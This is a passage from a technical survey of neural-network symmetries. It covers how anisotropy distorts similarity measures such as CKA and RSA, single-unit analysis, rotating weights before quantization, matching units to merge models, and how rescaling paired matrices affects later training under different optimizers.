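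Anisotropy can distort these measures even though they ignore rotation. Suppose two models each have 1,000 coordinates and share only one, which has a standard deviation of 50. The others are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The shared coordinate's variance is 2,500, so with enough inputs CKA is 2,500²/(2,500² + 999), or about 0.9998. Standardizing each coordinate first lowers CKA to 0.001. An outlier dimension that marks full stops in both models could therefore make them look almost identical even if they had nothing else in common.

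### The case for studying single units

Preferred axes give a stronger reason to study single units, particularly the hidden units of an MLP, where the activation function acts on each unit separately. If the native axes were arbitrary, studying one unit would reveal no more than studying a random direction. A single unit is also part of the model, so changing it requires no trained dictionary and introduces no reconstruction error.

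De Varda and colleagues cite several studies that find neurons specialized for particular aspects of language, including Han and colleagues (2026) on word forms and syntax. Other researchers, including Lakretz and colleagues (2019) and Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2025), switched off selected units and disrupted the ability associated with them. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because they show that the model uses those units.

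The main objection to analyzing individual units is that many of them respond to several unrelated features. De Varda and colleagues reply that such a unit can still carry more information about one feature than a random combination of units. This answers the claim that the axes are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that each axis has a single meaning. For example, two models could share an axis that mixes the same three features in the same proportions.

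Measurements of individual units support the objection. Simon, Adams and Zou scored features in ESM3 by the similarity of the inputs that activate them most strongly. Raw neurons scored near zero, well below SAE features. The survey of superposition describes single residual coordinates as a weak baseline for automated descriptions. Outlier dimensions are among the most clearly preferred axes in a language model, but the ones Timkey and van Schijndel studied mostly tracked punctuation and position.

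Single-unit analysis is therefore more justified for MLP units than for residual coordinates, which have a small advantage over rotated axes. Any claim about what a unit or coordinate means still needs its own evidence, preferably from changing it as well as observing it.

### Tools and their assumptions

| Tool | Assumption | What breaks it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Isotropy | A large mean, or a few directions with most of the variance | Standardize if the large values lie on native axes; otherwise whiten |
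| Uniformly random control directions | Isotropy | A few directions with most of the variance | Match the covariance, equalize the overall disturbance and report cosines with the tested direction |
| Covariance-matched control directions | Variance spread over many directions | One dominant coordinate, or few effective directions | Standardize; if few directions remain, use a different test |
| Removing a probe's direction | The direction holds all the relevant information | Copies of the information elsewhere, or a direction with little variance | Check the variance, train a new probe and remove a whole subspace |
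| SAE with random starting weights | Isotropy | A large mean, or very few effective directions | Start the bias at the center of the activations; whiten if necessary |
| Untrained network as a control | Structure in the activations comes from training | Token identity and architecture | Measure how abstract the features are, and add intermediate controls and causal tests |
| RSA and CKA | Arbitrary axes, and no dominant directions | Axes that match across models; outlier dimensions | Add a rotation test; standardize |
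| Single-unit analysis | Preferred axes, each with one meaning | Rotation symmetry; units that respond to several things | Compare with rotated axes, and change the unit to test its role |

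## Methods that use the symmetries training leaves intact

A function symmetry holds for every setting of the weights, so training can't remove it. Anyone working with a trained model can therefore pick whichever equivalent copy is easiest to compress, compare with another network, or train further.

### Rotation before quantization

Quantization stores each number in a few bits. A common 4-bit scheme divides a vector by a step size, equal to one seventh of its largest absolute value, and rounds the results to whole numbers from −7 to 7. For the vector (21, 1, −1, 1), the step size is 3, so the stored numbers are (7, 0, 0, 0), which represent (21, 0, 0, 0). The last three coordinates round to zero because the first one makes the step size too large to represent them.

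Every entry of a Hadamard matrix, scaled to be a rotation, is 1/√d or −1/√d. For d = 4, one such matrix has the rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), all divided by 2. It turns the vector (21, 1, −1, 1) into (11, 9, 11, 11). The step size is now 11/7, or 1.57, and rounding gives (11, 9.43, 11, 11). Rotating back gives about (21.2, 0.8, −0.8, 0.8), so the small coordinates are no longer rounded to zero, and the length of the error falls from 1.73 to 0.43.

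*QuaRot* applies this idea throughout a transformer, and the symmetries of each part determine how much extra computation it needs. Rotations of the residual stream and of a head's value coordinates can be merged into the weights, so they add no computation. Rotations of the queries and keys generally can't be merged, because rotary encoding comes between their weight matrices and their dot product. *QuaRot* therefore applies the same rotation to both while the model runs, after the rotary step, which leaves the dot product unchanged. The hidden units of an MLP have no rotation symmetry, so the method rotates their outputs after the nonlinearity and merges the inverse rotation into the next weight matrix. The rotations done while the model runs use a fast algorithm, which takes about 49,000 operations for 4,096 coordinates, compared with 16.8 million for an ordinary matrix multiplication.

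When *QuaRot* quantized weights, activations and cached keys and values all to 4 bits, perplexity rose from 3.32 to 3.79 for LLaMA-2 70B and from 5.47 to 6.10 for the 7B model. The best competing method that kept no coordinates at higher precision reached 14.26 on the 7B model.

*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2024) found that a random rotation lowered the kurtosis of LLaMA-2 7B's activations from above 200 in many layers to about 3. But rotated copies of the model that are equivalent at full precision differ after rounding, because rounding works on each coordinate separately. Across 100 random rotations, the 4-bit model's average score on reasoning tasks varied by 13 points. Random Hadamard matrices mostly gave better scores, but these still varied by 6 points. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the rotation to lower the quantized model's loss, keeping the model's weights fixed. The resulting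 4-bit model averaged 64.0, against 66.9 for the original.

*DFRot* (2024) traces the advantage of Hadamard matrices over random rotations to tokens with massive activations. Suppose one of a token's 4,096 coordinates is 1,000 and the others are about 1. A Hadamard matrix spreads the large value evenly, adding 15.6 or −15.6 to every coordinate. A random rotation spreads it unevenly, and the largest amount added to any coordinate is typically about 60. The quantization step size is therefore about 9 with the random rotation and about 3 with the Hadamard matrix.

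Even a rounding step of 3 is too coarse here, because the rotated values cluster around 15.6 and −15.6, and the other coordinates cause differences of only about 1 within each cluster. Rounding mostly erases these differences. *SignRot* (2026) finds that such clustering greatly increases the error in the layer where a massive activation first appears, and corrects it by flipping the signs of selected coordinates. Adding these sign flips to *QuaRot* gave better results on LLaMA-3 70B than *SpinQuant* did. The problem remains unsolved for tokens with several massive coordinates.

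By late 2026, rotation was a routine step. *Activation Denoising* (2026), for example, applies *QuaRot*'s rotations by default before storing weights in 3 or 4 bits. Recent work also examines how many coordinates to rotate together, since some newer number formats give each small block of coordinates its own step size. Rotating within blocks of 16 turns a single value of 20 into sixteen values of about 5, while rotating all 4,096 coordinates together leaves about 0.3 in each. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) describes this choice of block size. Rotating within small blocks takes less computation, but the block with the outlier still has larger values than the other blocks. *Rethinking Post-Training Quantization for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore combines local rotation with a separate step size for each group.

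### Matching the units of two networks

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. The small ReLU network used earlier had W₁ = (1, 2; 3, −1) and W₂ = (1, 4). Swapping its hidden units gives a copy with W₁ = (3, −1; 1, 2) and W₂ = (4, 1). Averaging the two networks gives W₁ = (2, ½; 2, ½) and W₂ = (2.5, 2.5), which makes the two hidden units identical. For the input (1, 0), the averaged network outputs 10, while the original and its copy both output 13.

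Researchers measure this kind of damage with the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between two sets of weights minus the average loss at the two ends. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most networks trained by SGD are linearly mode connected once their units are reordered to match.

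Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, gave practical ways to find that order. One runs the same inputs through both networks and pairs up units with similar activations. Another, weight matching, needs no data:

1. Choose a layer and hold the order of units in all other layers fixed.
2. Score every pair of units, one from each network, by the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.
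3. Use a standard assignment algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder the second network's units to match.
4. Repeat for the other layers until no order changes.

The repetition is necessary because reordering one layer changes which weights line up in the next. Finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard, so the procedure finds a good order that may not be the best, usually within seconds or minutes.

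After weight matching, the loss barrier vanished between networks trained on handwritten digits and between very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Ainsworth and colleagues described the ResNet result as the first of its kind. On ImageNet the barrier shrank by 67 percent, and some barrier remained there, in ResNets of ordinary width, and early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering of units can connect linearly, so linear connectivity depends on which solutions training finds as well as on the architecture.

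When networks branch from a shared early checkpoint, a low-loss line can connect them without any matching, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes.

### Low barriers without matching units

Two networks can have a low barrier between them without having the same units. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that sufficiently wide networks can be connected with their units in the original order if the final outputs are rescaled. The averaged network then runs both models side by side, because each model's weights produce almost no output from the other's activations. With equal weighting, layer ℓ outputs the sum of the two models' activations divided by 2^ℓ. This shrinks the final outputs, so they need rescaling, but the predictions are those of the two models combined.

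In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) produce this effect at smaller widths by ordering units to minimize interference instead of maximizing similarity. Their method merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, a case where weight matching performs poorly. There is little reason to expect two such networks to share features, so a successful merge does not establish that their units correspond. That claim requires comparing the units themselves, as the rotation tests do.

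For transformers, reordering is only one of many available changes. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, also used rotations of the residual stream and invertible changes inside attention heads. They compared choosing these changes by weight similarity with training them to lower the loss along the line between the models:

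| Method | Barrier, ViT-Base (images) | Barrier, Pythia-160M | Barrier, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.57 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.50 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Trained changes to one model | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Trained changes to both models | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Weight matching barely lowered the barrier, even with rotations included. The trained changes lowered it much further, to 0.18, though that still means roughly 20 percent higher perplexity. This result shows that the two models have copies with a low barrier between them, but it is weaker evidence that the models learned the same features, because the training optimized the barrier directly. Results also varied by model family, with the barrier staying low for Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters but much higher for OLMo-7B.

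A single change to one model can achieve any alignment that changing both can. Changing both still gave lower barriers, apparently because it makes the search easier.

### Giving units fixed roles

One could design the network so that each unit takes the same role in every run, instead of matching units after training. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) study layers whose weight matrix is F + D⊙W, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Training changes only W. The matrices F and D are the same in every run but differ from unit to unit, so swapping two units generally changes the function the network computes. For example, where an entry of D is zero, training can't change the corresponding weight.

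Giving units different input connections may not be enough to give them stable roles, because real inputs don't vary in every possible way. Suppose every input has the form (a, εa, b, εb), and unit 1 reads only the first and fourth coordinates while unit 2 reads only the second and third. To respond to b, unit 2 needs a weight of 1, while unit 1 needs a weight of 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, unit 1 would need a weight of 100. Training tends not to produce weights that large, so unit 2 takes the role. With ε = 1, the two units can do the same job with weights of the same size, so they are interchangeable on this data even though the architecture distinguishes them.

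Bürgin and colleagues call units identifiable when independent runs assign them the same features. They prove that large fixed weights in F can make units identifiable. When F dominates the trained part, the extra weight needed to swap two units' roles grows with the squared distance between their fixed weights, counting only directions in which the data varies. If the data varies in few directions and the layer has many units, some units' fixed weights will be close together in those directions, and their roles will be easy to swap.

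Their experiments support this. With F set to zero, networks trained on handwritten digits had a high barrier unless the researchers first matched the networks' units, even though the architecture had no exact reordering symmetry. With large fixed weights, the barrier was low without matching. On synthetic data, averaging two networks with 64 hidden units and large fixed weights lowered accuracy by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in 2 dimensions, but by only 6.1 points when it varied in 32.

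Identifiable units would make it easier to study the same unit across runs, but large fixed weights restrict what the units can learn. In the extreme case, a two-layer network stays close to its random starting features and can't approximate some functions well.

### Rescaling paired matrices

Rescaling a query matrix and its key matrix in opposite directions changes later training under gradient descent, and Kim proves that it does so under every standard optimizer.

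Let A and B be such a pair, replaced by cA and B/c, which divides the first gradient by c and multiplies the second by c. For the two models to stay equivalent, the step for the first matrix must become c times larger, since the matrix itself is c times larger. If Ψ(x) is the step computed from a matrix's gradient history x, this requires

Ψ(x/c) = cΨ(x) for every c > 0.

Smaller gradients must therefore produce larger steps. Suppose that multiplying all gradients by s multiplies the step by sᵏ. Setting c = 2 gives 2Ψ(x) = 2⁻ᵏΨ(x), so the step must be zero unless k = −1. But k is 1 for gradient descent, whose steps shrink with the gradients, and 0 for Lion and for Adam without its small constant, whose steps don't depend on the gradients' scale. With the constant, Adam's steps stay bounded as the gradients shrink, which Kim shows also rules out equivariance. The k = 0 argument also applies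 to Muon, although Muon is equivariant under rotations.

The theorem assumes that each matrix's step depends only on its own gradients, apart from weight decay, so it does not apply to rules that combine information from both matrices. For example, multiplying A's gradient by the squared size of B's gradient gives a step that scales correctly, because (1/c) × c² = c.

A model with two weights, output ab and loss (ab)²/2, shows how large the effect can be. From (1, 1), one Adam step with learning rate 0.1 gives (0.9, 0.9) and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.33. From the equivalent start (100, 0.01), the same step gives (99.9, −0.09). Each weight again changes by 0.1, which is tiny relative to the first weight but ten times the size of the second, and the loss rises to about 40.

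Kim then tested rescaling in a language model with 123.8 million parameters. After 10,000 training steps, Kim reset the optimizer and continued from four copies of the checkpoint for another 5,000 steps. Three of the copies had rescaled matrix pairs, with larger factors in deeper layers. The edit changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001 at the restart, but it had a large effect by the end:

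| Continuation | Final perplexity, average of seven seeds |
|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | 20.84 |
| Rescaled | 24.62 |
| Rescaled, then fully rebalanced every 50 steps | 20.85 |
| Rescaled, then partly rebalanced every 50 steps | 20.85 |

The rescaled model finished 3.78 worse on average, and rebalancing removed nearly all of that gap. Rebalancing gives both matrices in a pair the same size, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the sizes are 8 and 2, it halves the first matrix and doubles the second, so both become 4. Every rescaled copy of a pair has the same balanced version, so balancing before a restart removes the difference between copies. If the optimizer keeps its running averages, they must be adjusted to match.

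Rebalancing didn't improve ordinary training. In a 101-million-parameter model with no imposed imbalance, perplexity was 22.91 with rebalancing and 22.88 without. Imbalances do arise naturally. In the deep layers of Pythia-410m, the query and key matrices came to differ in size by a factor of up to about 6. The largest factors in Kim's edits were much greater, reaching about 100 in the 101-million-parameter model, so the experiments don't show that natural drift does comparable harm.

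### Running a model and training it further

Two models that compute the same function can be treated as equal when they are run at sufficient precision, but they may train differently from then on, depending on the optimizer and on the change that turns one model into the other. The table applies when the optimizer starts afresh and the normalization gains are already folded into the weights.

| Change to a trained model | Same outputs? | Equivalent further training with gradient descent? | With Adam? |
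|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder hidden units or heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rotate the residual stream | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rescale a matrix pair | Yes | No | No |

Rotating a model for quantization is safest after the last training step. If a rotated model needs more training with Adam, undoing the rotation first restores the original coordinates. Balancing serves a similar purpose for rescaled pairs of weights.

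The amount of harm varies among the cases marked "No" in the table. Rotating the attention heads of Singh's transformer before training with Adam hardly changed its final accuracy, whereas Kim's rescaled models ended up clearly worse. Rescaling enlarges one matrix and shrinks the other, so Adam's steps become too small for the first and too large for the second, while rotation leaves the scale of both unchanged.
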